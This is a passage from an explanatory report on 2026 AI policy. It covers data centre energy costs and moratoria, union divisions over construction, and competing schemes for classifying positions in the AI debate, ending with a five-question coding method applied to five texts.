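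The House passed the bill by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September 2026, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* (2026). Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator, then blocked it because he thought it was too weak, and proposed his own measure (CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026)). Any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in January will have to start again.

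People in almost every camp can support this kind of rule. Amodei thinks AI companies should cover any rise in electricity prices they cause, and Anthropic has promised to do so. An accelerationist can also accept that companies should pay for what they use. Paying for a substation probably wouldn't stop many projects, since chips and servers make up about 60% of a data centre's capital cost.

A data centre's water use matters most to the places near it. Some of the largest data centres use as much as 5 million gallons a day, according to *Everybody Hates Data Centers* (Messersmith-Glavin, 2026). At 300 gallons a day per household, that would supply more than 16,000 homes. Companies can use less water by cooling with air or recirculating the same liquid, but this often takes more electricity. A rule that limits only water use could therefore increase emissions from power plants.

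Reporting duties would help people see how AI affects both jobs and the environment. Sanders's data centre bill would require the energy secretary to publish a quarterly report on each AI data centre's water and energy use, emissions, noise, and the number of temporary and permanent jobs it had created. A town could then compare a developer's promises with results elsewhere. Publishing these figures wouldn't slow AI, but it could help a government enforce a frontier pause by showing which sites used enough electricity for a large training run.

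### Moratoria on data centres

Many communities have gone further and stopped construction. By December 2026, five states had suspended approvals for new data centres, and about 700 cities and counties had passed bans or temporary halts, according to Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026). In August, the law firm McGuireWoods had counted more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions (*State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026)). The two sources may have counted different things, but opposition grew quickly. In polls by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the share of Americans against a data centre in their area rose from 49% in March to 61% in July (Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026)).

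New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused environmental permits for the largest new data centres for up to a year. She said demand from AI threatened to raise electricity bills and drain the state's resources, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). State legislators had passed a stricter bill in June. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, reported on 2 December that the bill was on its way to the governor.

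Hochul is a Democrat, but Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, also paused new connections to the electricity grid until the state completed an audit. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. The incoming governors of Maine and Georgia have both called for a pause (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

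The most far-reaching proposal is the national moratorium that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March. It would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. Under those laws, the government would have to approve AI products before release, prevent job displacement and ensure that the public shared in the wealth AI creates. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would have to provide union jobs and get the consent of nearby communities.

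| Measure | Data centres it covers | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | New electricity agreements for 100 megawatts or more | Make regulators consider charging the customer for the full cost of grid upgrades | Passed by the House, blocked in the Senate in September |
| New York executive order | 50 megawatts or more | Pause state environmental permits for up to a year | In force |
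| New York Responsible Data Center Development Act | More than 20 megawatts | Pause certain permits for a year and add lasting obligations | Passed by both houses, on its way to the governor |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Any that develop or run AI at scale, and others above 20 megawatts with certain high-powered equipment | Stop construction and upgrades until Congress passes the required protections | Introduced in both houses of Congress |

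Several House Democrats called again for the national moratorium on 17 November, after their party had won both houses of Congress (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). The moratorium would still need enough Republican votes to override Trump's likely veto.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says a moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services (Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). This objection is stronger against an indefinite national ban than against a one-year pause in one state. Hospitals and banks can manage with existing data centres for a while, but their needs will grow. Sanders's moratorium could last for many years, because Congress would have to settle some of the hardest questions in AI policy before anyone could build again.

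### Using a pause to strike a deal

*The Data Center Pause We Need* (Bernstein and Bloom, 2026) calls for a pause that ends in a bargain between AI companies and the public. Jared Bernstein was President Biden's chief economist, and Ron Bloom helped lead the Obama administration's rescue of the car industry. They argue that AI companies want more computing power and the public wants jobs and protection from the costs, so each side has something to offer the other.

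Their deal has three parts:

- Project labour agreements would set wages, benefits and working conditions before construction started. Unions would promise not to strike, and every contractor would have to follow the terms.
- Community benefits agreements would give residents cheaper electricity and water, local hiring and money for roads and schools. An independent local body would monitor them, and companies that broke them would pay penalties.
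- A longer-term industrial policy would move more production of equipment to the United States, which imports well over 95% of its servers.

Companies have good reason to accept the labour agreements, because a strike can delay a project that costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to finance. The plan to move manufacturing is harder to negotiate during a pause, because new factories take years to build. Bernstein and Bloom acknowledge that this part would take much longer than the others.

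A town acting alone has little bargaining power if a developer can go to the next county. As more places refuse, developers have fewer alternatives and have to offer more. In Maryland, a company promised a record $110 million for local schools and amenities in exchange for permission to build on 2,100 acres. Local politicians still put the project on hold after activists objected, according to Labor Notes.

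Bernstein and Bloom's deal would mostly help people who build data centres or live near them. A translator in another state who loses her work to AI would get nothing from a new school beside a data centre in Maryland. Bernstein and Bloom therefore say the deal should be part of a wider settlement, with rules on AI safety, protection for workers affected by AI and ways to share the economic gains. But local negotiators can't deliver any of that, and Congress could easily let construction resume without finishing the rest. Sanders's bill guards against this by keeping the moratorium in place until the protections are law, but this would make the halt much longer.

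### Why construction unions disagree with other workers

Construction workers gain from data centres long before AI affects most other jobs. Boilermakers Local 154 in Pennsylvania had recruited no apprentices for four years but now has a class of more than 200, according to Fortune (2026). Jacobin cites an industry survey estimating that union members do about a third of data centre construction, three times their share of construction work overall.

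The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), an electricians' union, asked its members in May to press Congress not to ban data centre construction, according to Jacobin. Don Slaiman, an IBEW official, argues that if unions refuse the work, companies will build in states where unions are weaker. Some building trades unions have also joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to oppose moratoriums, Bomey reports.

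Unions whose members are more likely to lose work to AI often take the other side and support limits on data centres. Leaders of National Nurses United, the Flight Attendants and the Office and Professional Employees have called for such limits, mostly because they fear that employers will use AI to automate work, monitor workers and weaken unions. *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), published on Portside, urges the whole labour movement to join them.

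The split also exists inside the construction unions. Members of nine local branches told Labor Notes about poor working conditions, and many worried about higher electricity bills. One electrician described 58-hour weeks on an Amazon site, and an apprentice in Ohio said there were almost no experienced electricians to train her. Both spoke under false names because union officials didn't want members to criticise the projects publicly.

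The jobs may not last long, because construction crews leave when a building is finished and a data centre needs relatively few people to run it. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites an Indiana power company's finding that data centres create 100 times fewer jobs per unit of power than other industries. Bernstein and Bloom's deal could still satisfy many construction unions, because it guarantees good terms on the projects that go ahead. It offers nurses and office workers much less unless Congress also passes the wider protections.

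### When a policy on power bills slows AI

A New Yorker who uses AI at work and hopes it will keep improving might support Hochul's moratorium because she thinks a proposed 200-megawatt data centre will raise her electricity bill. If each AI chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, that site could run 100,000 chips. Stopping the project would remove that computing power whether she was worried about her bill or about human extinction.

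Her motive puts her in the managed-progress camp, but her policy has partly the same effect as a frontier pause. How similar the effects are depends on what AI companies do next, since a moratorium in one state may only move construction elsewhere. By May, developers had asked to connect data centres with nearly 12 gigawatts of demand to New York's grid (Linklaters (2026)), but they often apply in several places and build in only some.

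A national moratorium would be much harder to avoid, and Sanders's proposal would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable protections. It would still restrict AI differently from a pause on frontier training, which lets companies keep selling their existing models. Under a data centre moratorium, a company could give its scarce chips to its best researchers and raise prices for everyone else, so hospitals and small businesses might run short of computing power before the frontier laboratories did.

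The effect on frontier AI would probably grow over time. A laboratory could at first use its existing data centres and those of other companies, and its researchers would keep finding more efficient methods. But if larger models kept needing more computing power, the shortage would eventually slow the laboratory too. Sanders's bill would make this happen sooner, because it would stop unfinished projects and upgrades to existing sites.

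The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) says the bill would slow AI development to "give democracy a chance to catch up". NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production* reports that at the press conference Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat" to the human race. In the bill's findings he quotes both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. He belongs in the managed-progress camp as well as the camp that wants AI paused or prohibited, because most of his conditions for ending the moratorium concern jobs, wealth, utility bills and the environment, which are the managed-progress camp's main concerns.

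Ocasio-Cortez supports the same policy but emphasizes different dangers. The March announcement listed "the future of humanity" among the things that harmful AI products threaten. The Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) replaces that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability". The change doesn't prove that she rejects Sanders's fears, since she still spoke of AI's "existential harm" to society, but it makes the bill easier to support for people who do reject them.

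One way to separate these motives is to ask whether someone would still want the moratorium if new data centres raised nobody's bills and used little water. The New Yorker in the example would not, but Sanders presumably would, since his other conditions would remain. November's votes against data centres are poor evidence of how many people want AI to slow down, because the results don't show why people wanted the restrictions.

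Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. Bernstein and Bloom partly agree, calling it a proxy for the fight over AI itself, though they accept that some local concerns are legitimate. The Maryland case gives this view some support, because even a very large payment didn't win residents over. But Spotlight PA (2026) describes the opposition as a series of separate local fights with different causes, and money for schools doesn't reduce noise or air pollution. Making companies pay for their electricity could end many of the protests without slowing AI much if local complaints matter most, but it won't end them if Amodei is right.

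People can also help advance AI even though they fear it. An electrician who is terrified of superintelligence but needs the work may help build the data centre used to train the next frontier model.

### Harms from AI already in use

Laws on AI's present harms usually restrict how people use AI rather than how capable it becomes. On 2 December 2026, the European Union began to ban "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Companies can still build better image models, provided the models aren't made for these purposes and have suitable safeguards.

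The EU added the ban through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to its AI Act that also delayed some protections. Under the Act, companies that provide AI for "high-risk" uses such as hiring must manage its risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but job applicants rejected by faulty software in early 2027 won't have these protections.

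Some American states already have narrower laws. Since January 2026, employers in Illinois may not use AI in hiring or dismissal if it has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, and must tell workers when they use it for such decisions. In California, a doctor or another qualified professional, not software alone, must make any decision by a health insurer to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Neither law does much to slow AI research. A single national law of the kind accelerationists want could override both, depending on how Congress wrote it.

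Governments can also use laws that predate modern AI. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argue that panic about extinction produces bad policy and that officials should apply existing law instead. The Federal Trade Commission did this in 2023, when it used its ordinary consumer protection powers to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after its system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters.

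The great advantage of existing law is that officials can use it without waiting for Congress. But it usually works only after someone has been harmed, and only if officials choose to enforce it. It works well when a pharmacy accuses innocent customers, because a court can compensate them, but much less well when an AI system helps someone start a pandemic. This is why Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models before release.

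Antitrust law complicates the choice. Wimbish and Dayen describe the leading companies' plans to coordinate a slowdown as forming a cartel, and suspect the companies' heavy spending may be the real reason for it. Officials who shared that view could use antitrust law to forbid an agreement on pacing. Even if they only wanted to protect customers from powerful companies, they would also remove a limit on how fast those companies develop AI. Congress could avoid the conflict by setting the limits itself, since companies don't need a private agreement to obey the same law.

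## How have the positions been sorted, and where does each scheme put this group?

People have published many schemes for sorting the AI debate since 2023. Most have three camps, though rarely the same three. The schemes differ mainly in whether they sort people by what they expect AI to do, such as whether it could wipe out humanity, or by what they want done about it. The managed-progress position is a view about what to do, and its supporters disagree widely about what AI will become, so sorting by expectations is likely to put them in different camps.

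### Three camps with different fears

In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders divide the AI debate into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The doomsayers fear that AI will kill or enslave everyone. The reformers object to harm it already does, such as biased policing. The warriors talk about national security, especially losing a race with China. Schneier and Sanders suggest telling the factions apart by whether they talk about safety, ethics, security or economics.

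Vocabulary can be a poor guide to what people believe. Schneier and Sanders put Sam Altman with the warriors because he wanted rules against criminals and terrorists that would also have held back smaller competitors. But he also signed the statement on extinction risk, which would make him a doomsayer. The label is also a poor guide to what people do. Schneier and Sanders point out that many researchers among the doomsayers were still developing AI at full speed.

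The managed-progress camp comes closest to the reformers, whose concerns Schneier and Sanders share. The two also propose an AI "public option", a publicly directed project that would develop AI alongside the companies. Supporters of such a project presumably want the technology to improve, but the description of the reformers doesn't include that goal.

The camps in *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, are doomers, realists and boosters. Doomers fear the end of the world, realists fear what powerful people will do with AI, and boosters fear that the world will miss its benefits. The post's author argues that any two camps can unite against the third, depending on the question:

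| Camp | Are AI's risks serious? | Is existential risk a big worry now? | Could AI match people within a few years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Realists | Yes | No | No |
| Boosters | No | No | Yes |

Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers. Two of these are contradictory, because nobody can worry greatly about extinction and also think AI's risks are trivial. The three camps cover only half of the remaining six. One missing combination is that of someone who expects AI to match people soon and worries about mass unemployment, but thinks extinction is very unlikely. Such a person could easily support managed progress. Another is that of people who answer no to all three questions. In the comments, readers suggested that this group is easy to overlook because people who think AI is unimportant seldom join the debate.

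The realist camp is also an odd mixture. It includes Timnit Gebru because she fears what large technology companies will do with AI, and the commentators Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind because they fear what China will do with it. These two fears could easily lead people to want opposite laws, since restraining American companies might help Chinese ones.

One reader also objected that calling a camp "realist" assumed it was right. Another noticed that the heads of the leading AI companies didn't fit any camp, because they fear AI and build it anyway. That reader thought Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed about how dangerous AI was and mainly disagreed about how hard it would be to make it safe. The author accepted much of this, but preferred to use only a few groups when explaining the debate to friends and family.

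Oldenburg and Papyshev compare existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars, using one text for each: MIRI's account of the dangers of superintelligence, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They chose these groups because each assesses the risks of AI differently, and they leave a full taxonomy to later researchers. In November 2025, Harvard University researchers used almost the same division for the Berkman Klein Center's public discussion *AI Triad*, calling the groups safetyists, accelerationists and skeptics.

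One text can't show how much the people in a group disagree. For example, MIRI and Amodei both fear catastrophe, but MIRI wants a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, while Amodei wants to keep building. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three groups treat AI's future as largely fixed. That criticism is hard to reconcile with their own conclusion that DAIR's researchers think people can reshape AI or reject it.

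This scheme has no category for managed progress, whose supporters share the accelerationists' hopes for the technology and the critical scholars' concern about present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev's own position also falls outside the scheme, since they recommend pragmatic regulation in place of all three visions.

### Three predictions

Alex Amadori and his co-authors sort experts purely by what they think AI will do. They work at ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and Conjecture, an AI safety company. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, describe these views:

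- The dominance doctrine predicts that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to overpower everyone else.
- The extinction doctrine predicts that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence, which will probably lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of power.
- The replacement doctrine predicts that AI will take over many or most human tasks without overturning the basic structure of the economy or the system of separate states.

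Two questions are enough to place someone in one of three doctrines. The first is whether superintelligence will arrive soon and transform the world. Anyone who says no belongs with the replacement doctrine. The second question, for those who say yes, is whether its builders can control it. People who think they can belong with the dominance doctrine, and people who think they can't belong with the extinction doctrine.

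Concerns about jobs and inequality mostly appear under the replacement doctrine, along with proposals for a universal basic income and for shifting taxes from labour to capital, so most of the managed-progress camp would fall there. But the same category includes Andreessen, who rejects a basic income. He expects automation to make existing goods very cheap and create demand for new kinds of work, although he has also speculated that venture capital might be the last job left. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that this is the most varied of their categories. Its members can agree that AI will replace most workers but disagree completely about what the government owes those workers.

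Amodei doesn't fit into one category either. Amadori and colleagues treat his essay on AI's benefits as an example of the replacement doctrine and cite another of his essays when describing the dominance doctrine. They also list his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of disaster, which includes deliberate misuse, alongside estimates from people who fear extinction. They admit that many experts hedge between the doctrines but think the categories still help explain individual predictions.

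They also expect people's predictions to influence policy. A government that believes in the dominance doctrine might take extreme measures to stop other countries from developing advanced AI, while one that believes in the replacement doctrine would see such measures as needlessly provocative. This is plausible for foreign policy, but people's predictions are a much less useful guide to who will support wage insurance or a tax on automation, because those disputes are mostly among people who already expect AI to replace workers.

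### Sorting by what people want

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark (2025), who heads the Future of Life Institute, divides the community by what its members want to build. He says Camp A wants to race to superintelligence safely, usually because its members think somebody will build it anyway, while Camp B doesn't want anyone to race. People in both camps signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so concern about that risk doesn't distinguish them. Tegmark thinks signing the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence does. He invited the heads of all the American frontier companies to sign it, and none did.

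Tegmark says that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to want binding standards like those for medicines, which require companies to show that a product is safe before selling it. Amodei's proposals in November 2026 don't fit this pattern. He wants to keep building more powerful AI, as Camp A does, but also wants a government agency to be able to block training. An OpenAI employee who commented on Tegmark's post is another exception. The employee agreed that AI needed thoughtful regulation but declined to sign the statement, because nobody had agreed on a definition of superintelligence and a prohibition might push developers into secrecy.

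Other readers wanted more categories. One proposed a third group for people who don't know whether stopping the race or making superintelligence safe will be easier, and who want to fund both. Another pointed out that Camp B combines people who never want superintelligence with those who would accept it once it was safe. Several replied that this difference could wait, since both groups would support the same moratorium now. Some also worried that asking people which side they were on would turn a policy disagreement into a conflict between groups.

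A supporter of managed progress could join either camp. Tegmark expects binding standards to produce controllable AI tools that cure diseases and make people more productive, so someone can join Camp B without giving up on progress. But most people who want managed progress, such as union officials or nurses worried about their jobs, don't belong to the AI safety community, and Tegmark didn't design his scheme for them.

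Daniel Castro's scheme covers a wider set of policies. His *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, published by the Center for Data Innovation after the November midterms, describes two possible coalitions. A populist coalition would unite progressive Democrats with populist Republicans who distrust big technology companies, and a pragmatic one would unite members of both parties who want AI to spread quickly through the economy.

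| Policy | Castro's populist coalition | Castro's pragmatic coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Moratoriums on construction | Operators pay a fair share of electricity costs and meet environmental standards |
| AI development | Pauses and broad regulation of models | More federal money for safety research |
| Workers and wealth | Heavy taxes on AI companies, or a public stake in their wealth | Help for workers to move into more productive jobs |

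The managed-progress camp supports both populist and pragmatist policies. Someone who wants to tax AI companies to fund wage insurance and make data centres pay for their own power lines would side with the populists on the tax and the pragmatists on the power lines. The two coalitions aren't mutually exclusive either. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act almost unanimously, so nearly all House members in both must have voted for it.

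Castro favours the pragmatic coalition, as his choice of names suggests. He says the populists may have some legitimate concerns but thinks their programme as a whole would limit the technology's benefits. His scheme has no place for someone like James Hughes, who wants public ownership and generous universal services but also rapid technological progress.

### Guides to who's who

Journalists often sort well-known people instead of arguments. An AFP guide from September 2026, which eNCA ran as *Doomers and boosters*, lists Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Tegmark and Yudkowsky among the doomers, and Andreessen, David Sacks, Jensen Huang and Yann LeCun among the accelerationists. It places large companies that "try to proceed carefully", such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, between the two groups. AFP adds that these companies have long experience of talking about safety while keeping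 regulation to a minimum.

AFP's middle group therefore has little in common with managed progress. A company that lobbies against regulation is unlikely to want the government to decide who pays for AI's effects on workers. The guide also has no category for unions or AI ethics researchers, and it mentions opponents of data centres only in passing. The people it calls doomers have little in common except that they have voiced alarm in public. Amodei, for example, runs one of the companies that Yudkowsky wants governments to stop.

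People can also share views without belonging to the same community. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* counts a group as a tribe if its members share core beliefs about AI and feel a sense of camaraderie. They must also see AI as more than a new product or their day job, and share some infrastructure such as events, funding or online forums. By this test, AI safety and effective accelerationism are tribes. So are the Trump-aligned technology investors and the part of Trump's political base that distrusts them.

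Justen decided that "AI as normal technology" wasn't a tribe, because nobody was holding conferences, lobbying or spending millions to promote it. That judgement is a little out of date now that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have helped start a research organisation. But the managed-progress camp as a whole still doesn't meet Justen's conditions. Unions have money and hold conferences, but their members came together over work and pay rather than a shared belief about AI.

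Justen leaves out "China hawks" for a different reason. Almost everyone in Washington says they want to beat China, including people on opposite sides of the dispute over chip exports. A goal that people use to justify opposite policies can't identify a group, and the same may be true of wanting AI to "benefit everyone".

### What the schemes sort by

The table below compares the main schemes by the question that does most of the sorting, which isn't always the one their authors emphasise.

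| Scheme | Categories | Question it really sorts by | Where the managed-progress camp lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Sanders | Doomsayers, reformers, warriors | Which danger do people talk about most? | Mostly with the reformers |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | Existential-risk proponents, accelerationists, critical scholars | How do people assess AI's risks? | In no category, but with something in common with accelerationists and critical scholars |
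| Amadori and colleagues | Dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines | What will advanced AI do to the world? | Mostly under replacement, beside people who oppose its policies |
| The LessWrong post | Doomers, realists, boosters | What do people fear most? | Mostly with the realists, except those who expect very capable AI soon |
| Tegmark | Camp A, Camp B | Should anyone race to build superintelligence? | In either camp, but mostly outside both |
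| AFP, on eNCA | Doomers, accelerationists, a cautious middle | How alarmed are people in public, and do they resist regulation? | In no category, apart from a few people among the doomers |
| Castro, for the Center for Data Innovation | Populist and pragmatic coalitions | Should Congress restrain AI or promote it? | In both |

Four of the seven schemes sort mainly by what people expect or fear from AI. Tegmark and Castro sort by what people want done, and AFP mixes the two.

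Sorting by what people want doesn't solve the problem by itself, because Tegmark's and Castro's schemes don't give managed progress a single place either. Tegmark asks only about superintelligence. Castro combines a dozen policies into one choice, though a person could reasonably support half the policies on each side. Both schemes suit a narrower purpose. Tegmark wanted to show that people who share a fear can disagree about what to build, and Castro wanted to persuade Congress to choose one agenda over another.

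### Why so many people claim the middle

Writers who reject the usual camps often describe two extremes and place themselves between them. *Tech Realism*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, contrasts "Reckless Optimists" with "Reactionary Pessimists". Third Way's position combines safety rules, consumer protection and help for workers, while allowing innovation to continue. This position describes managed progress better than any category in the seven schemes. Castro objects that it leaves out what the government should do to help AI spread and deliver benefits.

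Others have claimed the middle for different reasons. CSIS's *Between Acceleration and P(Doom)* argues that both extremes wrongly treat AI as a flood that reaches everyone at once. In this account, builders of data centres are already in demand while paralegals and insurance adjusters face an uncertain future, so it matters who captures the gains. In The American Conservative, a supporter of "AI realism" wants the political right to reject "both uncritical acceleration and reactionary panic". The writer distrusts technology companies' influence on conservatives and asks who will govern the machines.

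These writers could all call themselves moderates and still disagree about most laws. Whether a position is in the middle depends on which extremes someone has chosen. If the extremes are a permanent ban and no regulation, almost everyone is in the middle, including Google's lobbyists and the nurses who want limits on data centres.

The debate may have more than two ends. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) described at least three extremes. Some people wanted to prevent doomsday, Andreessen wanted companies to build as fast as they could, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, was firmly critical of the industry. Someone halfway between Andreessen and the people trying to prevent doomsday might still be far from Whittaker, so calling that person a moderate would leave out what Whittaker cares about most.

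### Separating the questions

Bristow and colleagues think the problem starts with treating camps as if every possible view belonged to exactly one. They argue that the stereotyped camps of AI ethics and AI safety overlap, contain internal disagreements, and fail to represent people who agree with parts of both. In 2023, ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* similarly described the factions as fairly fluid, even when they seemed to contradict each other.

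Bristow and colleagues also think sorting people into camps can make a conflict worse. They compare AI with climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic, where political division made it harder to respond. When a person's view on one issue reveals all their other views, opponents can easily stereotype them. If views are more mixed, each side has members who can explain the other side's arguments to people who trust them. For example, an AI safety researcher who campaigns against biased hiring software may persuade colleagues who would ignore the same argument from a critic of their field.

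Bristow and colleagues list nine questions on which people disagree, rather than proposing new camps. The questions include whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether recent progress is a real leap and whether freely available models will become dangerous. Most concern facts about AI or AI companies, and very few are directly about what anyone should do. So even these critics of the two-camp view pay more attention to people's beliefs than to what they want.

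A shorter set of questions can cover both. The first two below are about expectations and the other three are about policy:

1. Expected capability: will AI match or exceed the best people at most intellectual work within about ten years?
2. Catastrophic risk: is the risk of extinction or a similar disaster high enough to influence policy now?
3. Desired pace: should companies or governments slow or stop the development of frontier AI?
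4. Rules on use: should new laws limit how people and organisations use AI?
5. Sharing gains and costs: should new public policies change who profits from AI and who pays for its effects?

The first two questions need to be separate because a person can expect very powerful AI and think it will be safe, as many accelerationists do. Pace and rules on use also need separate questions, because a law against biased hiring software would do little to slow research.

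Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers. A scheme with four camps puts an average of eight combinations in each camp, and a scheme with three puts more than ten. Some combinations may be rare, and only surveys can show which ones people hold. But the large number of combinations in each camp explains why people so often complain that no camp describes them.

Someone who answers yes to the last two questions can support managed progress whatever they answer to the first three, as long as they don't want a permanent ban. That allows eight of the 32 possible combinations of answers. If a yes to either of the last two is enough, 24 combinations qualify. Either way, the answers to the first two questions can't identify the group, because it includes people with all four combinations of expectations.

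### Five texts, five questions

The method is easier to judge on real texts. This table codes five, using "silent" where the writers gave no clear answer:

| Text | Very capable AI soon? | Catastrophe a reason to act now? | Slow or stop frontier AI? | New rules on use? | New policies to share gains and costs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Yes | No | No | No | No |
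| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Yes, by implication | Yes | Yes | Silent | Silent |
| Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Silent | Silent |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bernstein and Bloom's *The Data Center Pause We Need* | Silent | Silent | Yes in effect, no in aim | Yes | Yes |

Andreessen is the easiest to code. He expects an "intelligence takeoff", dismisses existential risk and thinks any delay will cause deaths. He doesn't discuss laws on particular uses of AI, but he is hostile to precaution and "tech ethics", so the most reasonable answer there is no. His last answer is less certain, since he accepts a welfare system that markets pay for. It counts as a no because he rejects a basic income and proposes no new way of sharing AI's gains.

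The 2025 statement's call for a prohibition makes its answers on risk and pace clear, but it only implies a yes to the first question. The signatories were responding to companies' plans to build superintelligence, but someone who thought those plans would take fifty years could also have signed. The statement is too short to cover policies on hiring software or income support, so coding these omissions as a no would be unfair to signatories who support both.

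Amodei answers the first three questions clearly, since he fears what AI could soon do and wants companies to take more time over each model. He doesn't answer the last two, because nothing in his three-part plan would limit how employers use AI or help people who lose their jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor get a no on the first three questions because they expect slow change, distrust estimates of extinction risk and oppose most restrictions on development. They get a yes on the last two because they support mandatory accident reporting and stronger safety nets.

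Bernstein and Bloom are the hardest to place. Their bargain over data centres doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes or whether it might cause extinction. They want to pause construction mainly to win better terms for workers and residents, though a pause could eventually slow frontier AI. They get a yes for rules on use because the wider settlement they want includes protection for workers affected by AI. Their clearest yes is for sharing the gains, which is the purpose of the deal.

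### What the coding gains and loses

People in different camps agree on some of the coded questions. Narayanan and Kapoor give the same answers as Bernstein and Bloom on the last two, so they could support some of the same laws without settling their views on a construction pause. Narayanan and Kapoor also give the same answer as Andreessen on pace, though they disagree with him about how quickly AI will change the world.

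It can also suggest what might change someone's mind. Narayanan accepts that evidence of AI rapidly improving itself could break his framework. Such evidence would challenge his answer to the first question and perhaps his answer on pace, but it would probably make Andreessen more enthusiastic. AFP's guide can't show this difference because it sorts people by their present stance, not their reasons for it.

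It also matters to record silence separately from opposition. Amodei's September essay looks indifferent to workers if the two are treated as the same, but in June he had proposed wage insurance and possible long-term income support. Coding everything he wrote that year would change his last answer to yes and put him in the managed-progress camp. The method therefore works better for texts than for people, unless the person coding has read enough of someone's work to fill in the gaps. The LessWrong post came to a similar conclusion after Melanie Mitchell, whom it had called a realist, turned out to accept that existential risk was possible but give it a lower priority.

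The scheme's biggest loss is the difference between a ban, a pause and a slower pace, which all count as a yes to slowing or stopping AI. In the table, the *Statement on Superintelligence* and Amodei's essay therefore get almost identical codes, although the first calls for a prohibition and Amodei wants to keep building. One solution is to allow four answers to that question: don't slow down, slow down, stop until conditions are met, or stop forever. That would separate the two texts but double the number of combinations to 64.

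A yes-or-no answer also hides differences of degree. Amadori and colleagues report that Yudkowsky puts the chance of extinction above 95%, several times Amodei's estimate of a disaster. Both get a yes on catastrophic risk, but the gap helps explain why Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt while Amodei runs an AI company.

The five questions miss some important disagreements. Schneier and Sanders see the debate as a contest over power, but none of the questions is about who should own or control AI. Hughes would consider public ownership of the best models and Amodei runs a private company that builds them, yet both could answer yes to sharing the gains. Adding a yes-or-no question about ownership would again double the number of combinations. The questions also leave out people's values. Bristow and colleagues think AI safety researchers tend to want the greatest benefit for the greatest number,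 including future generations, while AI ethics researchers tend to put the worst-off first. Two people who differ in this way could give the same five answers and still disagree about how to spend a limited budget.

Three camp names are easier to remember than 32 combinations of answers. Camps such as Justen's tribes also capture friendship, funding and trust, which a set of policy answers doesn't. Knowing people's tribes is probably more useful for predicting who will attend a conference, though their answers to particular questions would be a better guide to whether they'll support a bill.

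The coding also depends on the coder's judgement. Two readers could test this by coding the same texts separately and counting how often they agreed. They would probably agree on nearly every answer for Andreessen's manifesto but could easily disagree about whether Bernstein and Bloom want to slow AI down.

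## Do people's actual views fall into camps?

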